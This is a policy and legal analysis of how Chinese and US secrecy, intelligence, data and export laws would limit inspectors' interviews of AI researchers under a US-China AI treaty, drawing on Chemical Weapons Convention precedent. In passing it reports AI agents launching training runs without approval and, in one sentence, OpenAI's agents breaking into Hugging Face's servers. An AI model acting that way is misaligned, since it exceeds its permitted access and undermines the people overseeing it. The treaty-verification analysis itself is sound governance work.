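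If the conduct is not serious enough to be a crime, state security officers can still act without a trial. They can warn a person, detain him for up to 15 days or fine him, normally up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000). The National Intelligence Law and the Data Security Law impose further duties.

The closest known case to a treaty interview at a technology company is that of a South Korean engineer at the Chinese memory chip maker CXMT, whom officers in Hefei detained in December 2023. South Korean media reported that the officers accused him of passing semiconductor information to South Korea, and in 2024 China's foreign ministry confirmed his arrest on suspicion of espionage. The public evidence does not show which information he is accused of revealing.

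Working for a foreign spy organisation is a separate crime that can bring a life sentence. Under the 2017 implementing rules of the Counter-Espionage Law, the Ministry of State Security decides which bodies are spy organisations and who their agents are. Dong Yuyu, an editor at the state newspaper Guangming Daily, regularly met foreign diplomats as part of his work. In November 2024 a Beijing court sentenced him to seven years for espionage. His family said the judgment, which the court did not publish, described Japanese diplomats he had met as agents of an "espionage organisation".

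If Chinese officials can treat an ambassador this way, an American inspector's official status will not reassure the researcher much. Beijing should vet the inspectors before they arrive, and the Ministry of State Security should confirm in writing that meeting them for a treaty interview is not espionage. A promise from another ministry would be weaker, because it would not bind the officers who might later investigate.

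### Answering the question in Hangzhou

An inspector might ask a researcher whether AI agents chose and launched training runs on his team last month. If he works on a classified project, he will have signed a pledge and should know not to answer without permission. If his work is not classified, the answer is probably not a state secret, but he cannot rule out that officials will later call it intelligence.

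| What he would reveal | Is it a state secret? | What else he could face | Who could approve the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether agents launched training runs | Probably not, unless the project is classified | A charge of supplying intelligence | The host team, with the secrecy administration's written approval |
| A training recipe or data mixture | Not while officials treat it only as a trade secret | Charges over intelligence or trade secrets | The company and the secrecy administration |
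| An unpublished instruction from a regulator | Possibly | A charge of supplying intelligence | The agency that issued it, with the secrecy administration's approval |
| Work under a classified contract | Yes | Up to life in prison, or death in the gravest cases | The body that classified it, through the procedure for foreign recipients |

A truthful "yes" is more dangerous for the researcher than a truthful "no". Both would reveal unpublished facts about an AI company, but only the "yes" would show that a Chinese company had broken the treaty. Prosecutors could easily argue that revealing this harmed China's national interests. In the United States, use immunity could remove much of the danger of admitting a violation. In China, the danger would come from telling a foreigner about the violation, and an immunity order for the violation would not cover the disclosure.

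The officials who would later judge a researcher's answers are best placed to protect him. Before the interviews, the national secrecy administration could publish the agreed questions and rule that answers to them are neither state secrets nor intelligence. The Supreme People's Court could issue an interpretation instructing courts not to treat an answer the host team allowed as an unlawful disclosure. Neither step needs a new statute, but both would need the support of the Communist Party, whose central secrecy body directs secrecy work nationally under the State Secrets Law.

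China could also remove the problem for the main question by making the answer public. If a regulation required every large AI company to publish a monthly statement on whether agents had launched runs without approval, the 2025 rules would bar officials from classifying the statement. It would not count as intelligence either, because intelligence must be unpublished or unfit for publication. The inspector could then ask the researcher whether his company's statement was true. Answering "yes" would reveal nothing new, but answering "no" would still put him at legal risk, so he would need the secrecy administration's ruling to cover both answers.

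## Chinese laws on intelligence work, data and foreign requests for evidence

A ruling from the secrecy administration could protect the Hangzhou researcher from a state secrets charge, but other Chinese laws also affect what he may tell a foreigner. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 hardly restricts what he can say about his research, though it is the best known of these laws abroad and critics often cite it as proof that Chinese employees cannot deal openly with outsiders. The laws that require official approval before evidence, data or technology goes abroad matter more.

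### Helping intelligence agencies and keeping their secrets

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret whatever they know about that work. Under Article 14, intelligence agencies may demand "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". Officers with the right approval and documents may enter restricted places, question people and read files. A 2018 amendment left these duties in place.

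This law's only restriction on speaking is its duty of secrecy, which covers intelligence work, not AI research. A researcher whose team has had no contact with intelligence agencies can tell an inspector, without breaking this law, that AI agents launched the team's training runs. If a security agency had asked for one of those runs, perhaps to train agents to break into foreign networks, he could not say who wanted it or why. Leaking a state secret about intelligence work can lead to 15 days' detention, or to prosecution if the leak amounts to a crime.

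Under the duty to help, officers could ask the researcher what the inspectors wanted to know, and the secrecy duty would bar him from mentioning this at the next interview. If the inspectors had asked about one team's night-time runs, the officers might guess that someone on the team had talked to the inspectors. But a Chinese official would normally be in the interview room, so the state would already know the questions.

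### How far the law compels people to help

The duty to help with intelligence work raises a different worry in San Francisco. A Chinese inspector might learn a company's training recipe in an interview, and a Chinese citizen on the company's staff already knows it. The Chinese government could ask either of them to pass it on.

Tanner's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) called the obligations in China's National Intelligence Law "ill-defined and open-ended". The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes citizens' duty to cooperate with the intelligence and security agencies. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to help with intelligence work.

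Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, told American regulators in 2018 that Chinese intelligence agencies could ask only for help the law allowed, and that no Chinese law let them order a company to build back doors into its equipment. Jeremy Daum, an American specialist in Chinese law, has also argued that critics overstate what the law says. But he thinks the argument over wording matters little, because the government can pressure companies without this law. Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, made a similar point against Huawei's lawyers.

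The law requires intelligence officers to respect people's rights and forbids them to abuse their powers or disclose trade secrets. Anyone may report violations. However, the law gives people no way to have a court review a demand before they comply. Anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work risks dismissal or up to 15 days' detention. American intelligence agencies can also make secret demands of companies, but companies can challenge those demands before a judge.

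The law would make little difference to an inspector who works for the Chinese government, since reporting to it is already part of his job. It would matter more to an inspector who works for an international body, because officers could ask him to break his duty of confidence to that body and keep the request secret. Chinese police cannot reach a Chinese citizen on the San Francisco company's staff, but they may be able to reach her relatives, and officials could pressure those relatives without citing any statute.

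Both governments could promise not to use inspectors or interviewed staff for intelligence work, but a breach would be very hard to detect. Limiting what each inspector hears would be more effective. Excluding Chinese citizens from the interviews would be a mistake, because they include many of the people who launch training runs in San Francisco.

### Which disclosures need approval

Several Chinese rules require approval before someone gives information to foreign authorities. Each covers a different kind of information.

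| Rule | What needs approval | Who approves | Would it cover a treaty interview? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law, Article 4 | Evidence or help for a foreign criminal case | The anti-corruption commission, top court, prosecutors or security ministries, depending on the case | Only if the answers are meant for prosecutors |
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body | "Competent authorities", which the article does not name | Probably not an answer from memory, but possibly the logs |
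| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | The same, for personal information | Also unnamed | Possibly staff lists and account names |
| Technology export catalogue | Exporting a listed technology | Provincial commerce departments | Only a detailed answer about a listed method |
| State Council Decree 835 | Helping to carry out a foreign measure that China considers unlawful | The Ministry of Justice | Not if China has agreed to the interview |

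### Criminal evidence

China's criminal assistance law requires foreigners to get approval before conducting criminal proceedings in China, and people in China to get approval before providing evidence for such proceedings (China Daily, *Law of the People's Republic of China on International Mutual Legal Assistance*, 2018). According to Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, lawmakers wanted to stop foreign agencies from going directly to Chinese people and companies. The law sets no penalty of its own for breaking these rules.

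Global Law Office (2020), another Chinese firm, notes that the law applies to criminal inquiries, investigations, prosecutions, trials and the execution of sentences. Checking whether a state is keeping a treaty is not one of these. But if AI agents at the Hangzhou company had broken into an American company's servers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American prosecutors would want to ask the researcher much the same question as the treaty inspectors. If an FBI agent came with the inspectors, Chinese officials could reasonably call the interview part of a criminal investigation.

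The approval process would be far too slow for regular interviews. Han Kun (2024) reports that criminal assistance from China typically takes six months to a year, and that the law gives several approving bodies overlapping responsibilities. Conventus Law (2018) names the Ministry of Public Security and the Supreme People's Court among them. If both governments promised not to prosecute anyone on the basis of interview answers, treaty interviews would also fall outside this law.

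### Data and personal information

Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 is broader because it is not limited to criminal cases. Nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval. Global Law Office (2021) notes that an earlier draft covered only data requested by the foreign body. The final version also covers data that someone volunteers, so a whistleblower in Hangzhou who sent training logs to a foreign agency could break it. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000), according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021).

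Whether a treaty inspectorate is a "judicial or law enforcement" body depends on who employs the inspectors. The Chinese word for law enforcement, *zhifa*, also covers regulators, and Global Law Office thinks that even a company's filings with the SEC could need approval. An international inspectorate that reports to member states and cannot punish anyone doesn't fit the term well, and it is not a foreign state's agency. The term fits an inspector from the US Commerce Department better, because that department investigates and fines companies for breaking export rules. The US government could reduce the problem by borrowing inspectors from an agency that does not enforce laws against companies.

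The law defines data as information recorded electronically or in some other form. A researcher who says from memory that agents launched last month's runs is not obviously handing over a record, so he could probably answer the main question without approval under Article 36. No Chinese court appears to have decided this, and a cautious lawyer would worry if the researcher had read the logs that morning to prepare. Giving the inspectors a copy of the logs is plainly a transfer of data.

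Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, sets nearly the same rule for personal information. It binds whoever decides how the information is used, which is normally the company and not an individual researcher. Serious breaches of the law can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Staff lists and the account names in training logs would probably count as personal information. The company could replace names with numbers until the host team approves the interviews.

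A treaty could supply the approval that both laws require. The first sentence of Article 36 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2021) requires officials to handle foreign requests for data in accordance with China's laws and treaties. The personal information law also allows transfers abroad on conditions set by a treaty. An AI treaty could therefore settle who approves requests by naming the office that receives them, and could specify the kinds of record that office may release.

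### Technology exports

Under China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports, a company needs a licence from its provincial commerce department to export a restricted technology, and cannot export a prohibited one at all. In 2020 officials added several AI entries, including technology for recommending content to individual users, which many observers saw as a way to control any sale of TikTok. Other entries cover speech recognition and software that interprets what users say.

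No entry in the catalogue appears to cover general methods for training AI models or managing research agents. The export rules also concern transfers through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a treaty interview hardly fits any of these. A researcher should still ask before explaining how a listed method works. The commerce ministry could also add training methods to the catalogue after the treaty is signed.

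China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers military and dual-use items, including technical data. Giving a controlled item to a foreigner inside China can count as an export, as it can under the American deemed-export rule. The commerce ministry licenses exports of dual-use items and could issue a general permission for the agreed questions.

### The 2026 rules against foreign jurisdiction

In April 2026 China adopted State Council Decree 835, which lets the Ministry of Justice declare that a foreign government's measure exceeds that government's legal powers. Nobody may then help carry out the measure without the ministry's permission. The ministry has used this power twice, both times against European Union investigations into Chinese companies.

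One of these cases was about employees' emails. In April 2024 EU officials made unannounced visits to the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, to find out whether Chinese subsidies had given it an unfair advantage. According to China Daily (2026), Nuctech cited the Data Security Law in refusing to hand over data stored on servers in China, and EU courts rejected its challenge to the inspections. In May 2026 the ministry declared the EU's information demands unlawful. AsiaOne's *China orders entities not to comply with EU probe into Nuctech* reports that a European Commission spokesperson called them "standard measures".

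Mei's *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* (2026) explains that the company would break EU law by withholding the emails and Chinese law by handing them over, and that neither legal system accepts the other's order as an excuse. In August the ministry made a similar declaration about the EU's investigation of the online retailer JD.com, which had proposed to buy the German retailer Ceconomy (Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026)).

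These declarations are narrower than they sound. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* (2026) interprets the JD.com notice as an objection to demands for information held in China, not to the EU's investigation as a whole, but the notice does not specify which demands are unlawful. The decree also lets the ministry order particular people not to comply and put foreigners on a "malicious entity" list, which can bring visa bans and frozen assets. CMS found no public use of either power and no example of anyone obtaining permission to comply.

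An interview that China has agreed to in a treaty should not count as overreach, because Article 4 of the decree names treaties as a way to settle overlapping claims of jurisdiction (bilingual text in Sinocism, *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial*, 2026). The danger is that one side goes beyond the treaty. If American inspectors visited the Hangzhou company's California office and asked an employee to open messages stored on its Chinese servers, the request would look very much like the Nuctech case. In *New rules on supply chain security and measures to counter extraterritorial jurisdiction*, Roberts, Zhang and Ke (2026) expect that other foreign regulators will risk countermeasures if they demand documents held in China without a real connection to the case. The treaty should say which country's inspectors may ask for records that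 a company keeps in the other country.

### What China already allows

China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention is evidence against the claim that Chinese law makes foreign inspections impossible. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) reports in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that China had received 710 inspections up to March 2025. Not all of these were at factories, since 107 of the 467 inspections by the end of 2016 concerned chemical weapons that Japan's army had left in China during the Second World War.

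The State Council issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, two years before China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, and detailed rules followed in 1997. An office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs the system day to day and oversees local offices in the provinces and in some cities and counties. Ministries meet to settle problems and coordinate inspections, so an inspector does not have to seek approval from each one separately.

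Inspectors have the same right to interview plant staff in China as in the United States. Little is public about how Chinese officials choose and brief the staff who meet inspectors, or how often officials object to a question. Chinese law can therefore accommodate foreign inspectors, but outsiders cannot tell from the public record how candid the staff are.

Accounting offers a better comparison for AI companies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. For years Beijing would not let it inspect audit firms in China freely, and Article 177 of China's Securities Law bars foreign regulators from collecting evidence there directly. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges if the refusal continued. The board and Chinese authorities signed an agreement in August 2022, and American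 inspectors then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong examining audit files and questioning staff. That December the board said it had obtained complete access.

Beijing allowed these interviews through its own approval procedures, without repealing Article 177, and its officials assisted with them. The inspectors worked for an American body, and many of the people they questioned were employees of private firms, as they would be at an AI company. But the arrangement had features that an AI treaty might lack. The interviews took place outside mainland China, and Chinese companies stood to lose access to American investors if the talks failed. An auditor's files are also much less sensitive than a leading AI company's research.

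### How a treaty takes effect in China

Neither China's constitution nor its Legislation Law, which sets out who may make which rules, ranks treaties against ordinary statutes. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires the state to carry out its treaties in good faith, within limits that protect sovereignty and security. Those limits make Chinese courts unlikely to overrule the authorities. Some statutes, such as the Civil Procedure Law, give treaties priority in their own field, but the National Intelligence Law does not mention treaties.

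A researcher therefore cannot safely assume that a treaty right to interview him overrides a secrecy law. Beijing would have to make the two consistent, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress could do. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, any treaty that conflicts with Chinese statutes needs the committee's ratification. The committee can also interpret statutes, and its interpretations have the same force as the statutes themselves.

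The Standing Committee could ratify the AI treaty and decide at the same time that any answer the host team allows is a lawful disclosure under every Chinese law. This would cover more than a ruling by the secrecy administration, which cannot decide for the data, commerce or security authorities. The State Council could then write regulations for the interviews, as it did for chemicals, and give one office the power to approve questions, records and inspectors. Regulations alone would not be enough, because the Legislation Law reserves crimes and punishments for statutes.

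The intelligence agencies would need instructions from higher up not to interfere with the interviews. Under the National Intelligence Law, the central national security leadership directs their work. In practice, this is a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping. If Xi had personally backed the treaty, the commission could easily issue such an instruction, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether the agencies were obeying it.

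### The follow-up questions in Hangzhou

Suppose the Standing Committee has not yet made such a decision, and an inspector from the US Commerce Department asks the researcher whether agents launched his team's training runs. If he answers from memory, he probably needs no approval under the data laws, but he still risks a charge of supplying intelligence. If the inspector then asks to see the log, the host team should stop there until the company has approval under Article 36, because the Commerce Department enforces laws. The company also has to consider the personal information law if the log shows colleagues' names.

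Next, the inspector asks which chips the agents used. The question suits a treaty that limits computing power, but the answer could also reveal how Chinese companies obtain American chips despite export controls. A second State Council decree from 2026, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* (2026), lets officials act against anyone who breaks Chinese rules while collecting information about supply chains in China. A question that the treaty allows should not break those rules. But if the inspector's department could use the answer to punish a chip supplier, the Chinese official in the room would have good reason to object. The two governments could agree that inspectors may count the chips but not ask who supplied them.

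## What happens under the treaty when national law blocks an interview

A host country may still be breaking the treaty when its team stops an interview because national law forbids the answer. If the San Francisco researcher stays silent under the Fifth Amendment, she commits no offence. But the United States will have promised China that inspectors could find out what her team did, and China has little reason to care which American rule prevented it.

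### Why domestic law is usually no excuse

The general rule, in Article 27 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), is that a state may not use its own law to justify failing to carry out a treaty. China joined the convention in 1997. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

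The Medellín case shows how the rule works. In July 2008 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to take all measures necessary to stop Texas executing José Medellín while the court considered a request from Mexico. Texas executed him that August. In 2009 the court found unanimously that the United States had breached the order, even though American law allowed Texas to execute him.

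Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a narrow exception for a state that agreed to a treaty in violation of its own rules on who may conclude treaties. The state can escape the treaty only if the rule was fundamentally important and the violation was obvious to any other state acting in good faith. Nigeria tried a similar argument against a maritime boundary that its head of state had agreed with Cameroon in 1975, because Nigeria's Supreme Military Council had never ratified the deal. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 2002, finding that Cameroon could rely on a head of state's signature and had no duty to keep up with Nigerian constitutional law.

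This exception would hardly help with a refused interview, because the Fifth Amendment is not a rule about who may sign treaties. An American lawyer could cite *Reid v. Covert* to argue that no president has the power to promise something unconstitutional. But even American lawyers could disagree about how the amendment applies to a treaty interview, so the problem would not have been obvious to China.

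Whether a researcher's lawful silence breaches the treaty depends on what the government promised. It is always a breach if the government guaranteed that researchers would answer, but not necessarily if the government promised only that researchers would be available and that the government itself would supply the information.

### The exception for chemical inspections

The CWC has its own exception for challenge inspections, in paragraph 41 of *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account its constitutional obligations on property rights and on searches and seizures. It may not use this exception to hide a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion some other way. These rules are in an annex,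 but the annexes are as binding as the main articles, according to the same site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

In 1996 the Justice Department relied on this clause when it said that the United States would still be in compliance if a search were blocked, but its testimony did not mention the duty to offer other proof. It would be hard to say the United States had complied if it blocked a search and offered no other proof. The treaty suggests several ways to meet the duty. A plant can lift part of a cover, let inspectors look into a room from the doorway, or let them pick a share of the buildings to enter.

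The clause probably would not cover an engineer who refuses to talk, because it mentions property and searches but not self-incrimination, and it applies only to challenge inspections. Interviews come under a general rule in the same annex. If the host team objects that a question is irrelevant and the chief inspector insists on it, the question goes to the host government in writing. The inspectors may record any refusal, and the reason given, in their report. The rule does not deal with a witness who has a personal right to silence. The government might satisfy the rule by supplying the same facts from the plant's records, but no international court appears to have considered this.

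It would be safer for an AI treaty to name the right it protects in interviews, such as a person's right not to incriminate herself, than to copy the broad phrase "constitutional obligations." Article 53 of China's constitution requires citizens to keep state secrets, so Beijing could use that phrase to block almost any question.

### What the United States reserved for itself

Section 307 of the 1998 Act lets the U.S. president refuse an inspection of "any facility in the United States" if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The convention lets a state protect its secrets during a challenge inspection but gives it no right to refuse one. Only the treaty organisation's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection, by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. A president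 who used section 307 would therefore probably break the convention, and under Article 27 the statute would be no defence. No president appears to have used the power, which was still in force in January 2026 as the U.S. Code's *National security exception* (1998).

The convention lets states reject individual inspectors, so the president's unreviewable power to do so does not depart from it. But one ground for rejection in the Act is a risk to the country's "economic well-being", which could cover any skilled chemist from a competing country.

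The US ban on sending samples to foreign laboratories is a more serious limit. Inspectors carry portable equipment, but if it gives a doubtful result, the convention lets them send the sample to an approved laboratory abroad. Under the ban, they would have to use an American laboratory, even if the United States was the country under suspicion.

In early 1998, while the bill was pending, the arms control researcher Amy Smithson criticized these provisions in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology). She argued that the president's power to refuse inspections contradicted the duty to accept challenge inspections anywhere on American territory, and predicted that other countries would refuse American requests and block the analysis of samples abroad. In a 2003 report, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Congressional Research Service noted that some supporters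 of the treaty called such sections "treaty-breaking" and feared that section 307 would encourage other countries to copy it even if no president ever used it.

There is little clear evidence that other states copied it. Five years after the Act, the Congressional Research Service still described copying as a possibility. The prediction is also hard to test, because no state has requested a challenge inspection. In 2018 a gas attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people and injured more than 500, but Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, still described such a request as "uncharted territory".

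Defenders of the American provisions usually argue that the Senate would not have approved the treaty without them. Opposition was strong. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* warned senators that inspectors would demand to see their constituents' plants, files and databases. In September 1996 supporters postponed a vote because they were not sure they would win. The Senate approved the treaty the following April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than necessary, after the White House and senators agreed on 28 conditions.

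The defence is convincing for the ban on foreign laboratories and for the warrant rules, which were among those conditions. It is much weaker for section 307, the president's power to refuse inspections. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the conditions does not include that power, and the Senate passed the implementing bill in May 1997, a month after approving the treaty. Some senators may still have voted for the treaty because they expected such a power to follow.

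A treaty that makes no concessions to national law can fail altogether. The Cato Institute published similar constitutional objections to an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Bush administration rejected the protocol in 2001, partly to protect national security and commercial secrets.

A copy of section 307 would do more damage to an AI treaty. Several leading AI companies work for the Defense Department, so a U.S. president could determine that almost any interview "may" threaten national security. China would surely want the same power. If the treaty had only those two members, as it might, no other country could keep inspections going.

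### What inspectors learn from a refusal

When a researcher says "I cannot answer", the inspector does not know whether the researcher is obeying the law, hiding a violation, or both.

How strongly a refusal is evidence of a violation depends on how often innocent people refuse. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a team has let agents launch runs without approval. Researchers on a guilty team refuse to answer 80% of the time, and secrecy rules lead researchers on an innocent team to refuse 20% of the time. A refusal then raises the chance of a violation from 10% to about 31%. If the governments clear the question in advance, so that innocent researchers refuse only 2% of the time, a refusal raises the chance to about 82%. If everyone refuses, the chance stays at 10%.

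Guilty researchers would notice this too, and some would lie rather than stay silent. That would still help the inspectors a little, because a lie gives them a statement to check against the company's logs.

### Drafting for refusals

A good starting point is the duty to offer other proof under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The proof the host team can offer depends on the reason for the refusal.

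| Reason for the refusal | Other proof the host team could offer | What the inspectors still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| The San Francisco researcher fears incriminating herself | The company's log of her runs, and an interview with her manager | Whether she chose the runs or an agent used her account |
| Her answer would reveal controlled technology | A written answer that leaves out the technical detail | How the method works, which they seldom need to know |
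| She works on a classified project | A count of the project's chips | What the chips were doing |
| Chinese officials have not approved the Hangzhou researcher's answer | A written reply from the Chinese government | Whether he would have said the same thing |

This duty is weak because the inspected state picks the proof and "every reasonable effort" is vague. The treaty could set a deadline and let the inspectors choose a replacement, such as another member of the same team, for anyone who refuses. This would adapt the way chemical inspectors choose buildings.

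Written answers are easier for governments to accept, because officials can remove anything secret before sending them. Written answers can also provide information when one person refuses to speak. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court said that a company could not use its officers' privilege against self-incrimination to avoid written questions in a civil case, and had to appoint someone who could answer without incriminating themselves. But inspectors lose most of what makes an interview useful, because lawyers will write the replies and inspectors will no longer hear colleagues contradict each other. In return, they gain a statement for which the company or the government is plainly responsible if it is false.

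If the two sides agree on the questions in advance, the export, secrecy and data authorities can clear them before the interview, which removes most good-faith refusals. But the company can then rehearse its staff, and the list will not cover a kind of violation that nobody foresaw. Revising the list every year would help, and inspectors could put unlisted questions in writing between revisions.

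The treaty could also take effect only after both countries have cleared the researchers to be interviewed, as well as the questions. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress passed the implementing law only in October 1998, and President Clinton divided the work between agencies in June 1999. That month the United States had still not made the declarations about its chemical industry that the treaty required, according to Smithson's *Still Rudderless* (1999). An AI treaty could avoid this if, before it took effect, each government had to show the other its statute, licences and secrecy rulings for everyone with permission to launch large runs. A few trial interviews would show which laws the lawyers had missed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on similar trial inspections for chemical weapons in 1989.

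Waiting has two drawbacks. Every legislature and ministry that has to act could delay the treaty, perhaps for years while AI development continues. A list of cleared staff would also help the other side's intelligence service, so it should identify people by job and number, with names available only on the day of the interview. Companies would have to update the list as people joined.

Recording refusals in the inspectors' report takes little effort and would show, for example, that one company accounts for nine of a country's ten refusals. But the record can harm the person who refused, because noting that she claimed the right against self-incrimination suggests that she may have committed a crime. Inspectors could protect her better by using a single category for all legal reasons and leaving out names, but the other government would then learn less.

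A limit on lawful refusals would stop a government from using its secrecy law to shield a whole company. But if each side were allowed two refusals in every 30 interviews, a cheating company could use them to hide a violation. In the earlier example, 12 of the 300 people who could launch large runs knew about a violation. If those 12 refused to answer whenever inspectors picked them, and nobody else refused, the company would have about an 89% chance of staying within the limit in one round and about a 64% chance over four rounds.

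The United States also cannot promise that a third researcher will not claim her constitutional right, although it could offer her use immunity. If exceeding the limit counted as a breach, the government would violate the treaty by respecting its own constitution. It would be better if exceeding the limit automatically triggered extra checks, such as ten more interviews or access to another month of logs. An honest country would sometimes face unnecessary checks, but these would be easier to accept than an accusation of cheating.

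### How one refusal leads to another

Early chemical inspections showed that goodwill can run out quickly. Smithson reports that during one inspection in the United States, the inspectors had brought the wrong electrical adapter, and their hosts refused to lend them one or let them buy one nearby because it would not be approved equipment. Some of her evidence comes from anonymous interviews. She also notes that both sides later admitted mistakes and that the Americans became more cooperative.

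The dispute over industry was more serious. By mid-June 1999 inspectors had carried out 120 inspections at commercial plants worldwide, while US law still did not require American companies to declare anything. According to Smithson, Italy, China, France and Germany were among the states that threatened to stop inspections on their territory until the United States made its declaration.

Retaliation would be quicker with two parties. If a researcher in San Francisco claims the Fifth Amendment, Chinese officials may suspect that the US government is using her refusal to hide something, and they can withhold approval for an interview in Hangzhou the following week. American officials would say the cases differ, since their government could not force her to speak without offering immunity, while the Chinese government chose not to let the Hangzhou researcher speak. That distinction is fair,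 but the American inspectors would still not have their answer. Harack and colleagues compare unverified agreements to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who would both gain by cooperating fail to do so because neither can rely on the other. Refused interviews could return a treaty to that position.

Simple matching makes this worse. Suppose each side has 30 interviews per round, and two of its researchers have a genuine legal reason to refuse each time. Each government also blocks as many interviews as the other side refused in the previous round. Refusals on each side would rise from two to four to six, and by the fifteenth round nobody would answer. With four rounds a year, that would happen in the fourth year, although neither side had broken any limit on AI. If each government matches only the refusals above an agreed allowance of two, the number stays at two. The allowance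 gives a cheating company some room, but it also keeps honest refusals from spreading.

Some refusals will still look suspicious. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a serious enough breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to suspend it, but that would be a drastic response to one researcher's refusal to answer. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty set up a Special Verification Commission where the two governments could settle questions about compliance. An AI treaty could require a similar body to meet soon after a disputed refusal, for example within ten days, and forbid either side from cancelling interviews before it meets. The host government would have to identify the law that blocked the answer and propose other proof, and the inspectors would have to explain why they needed more.
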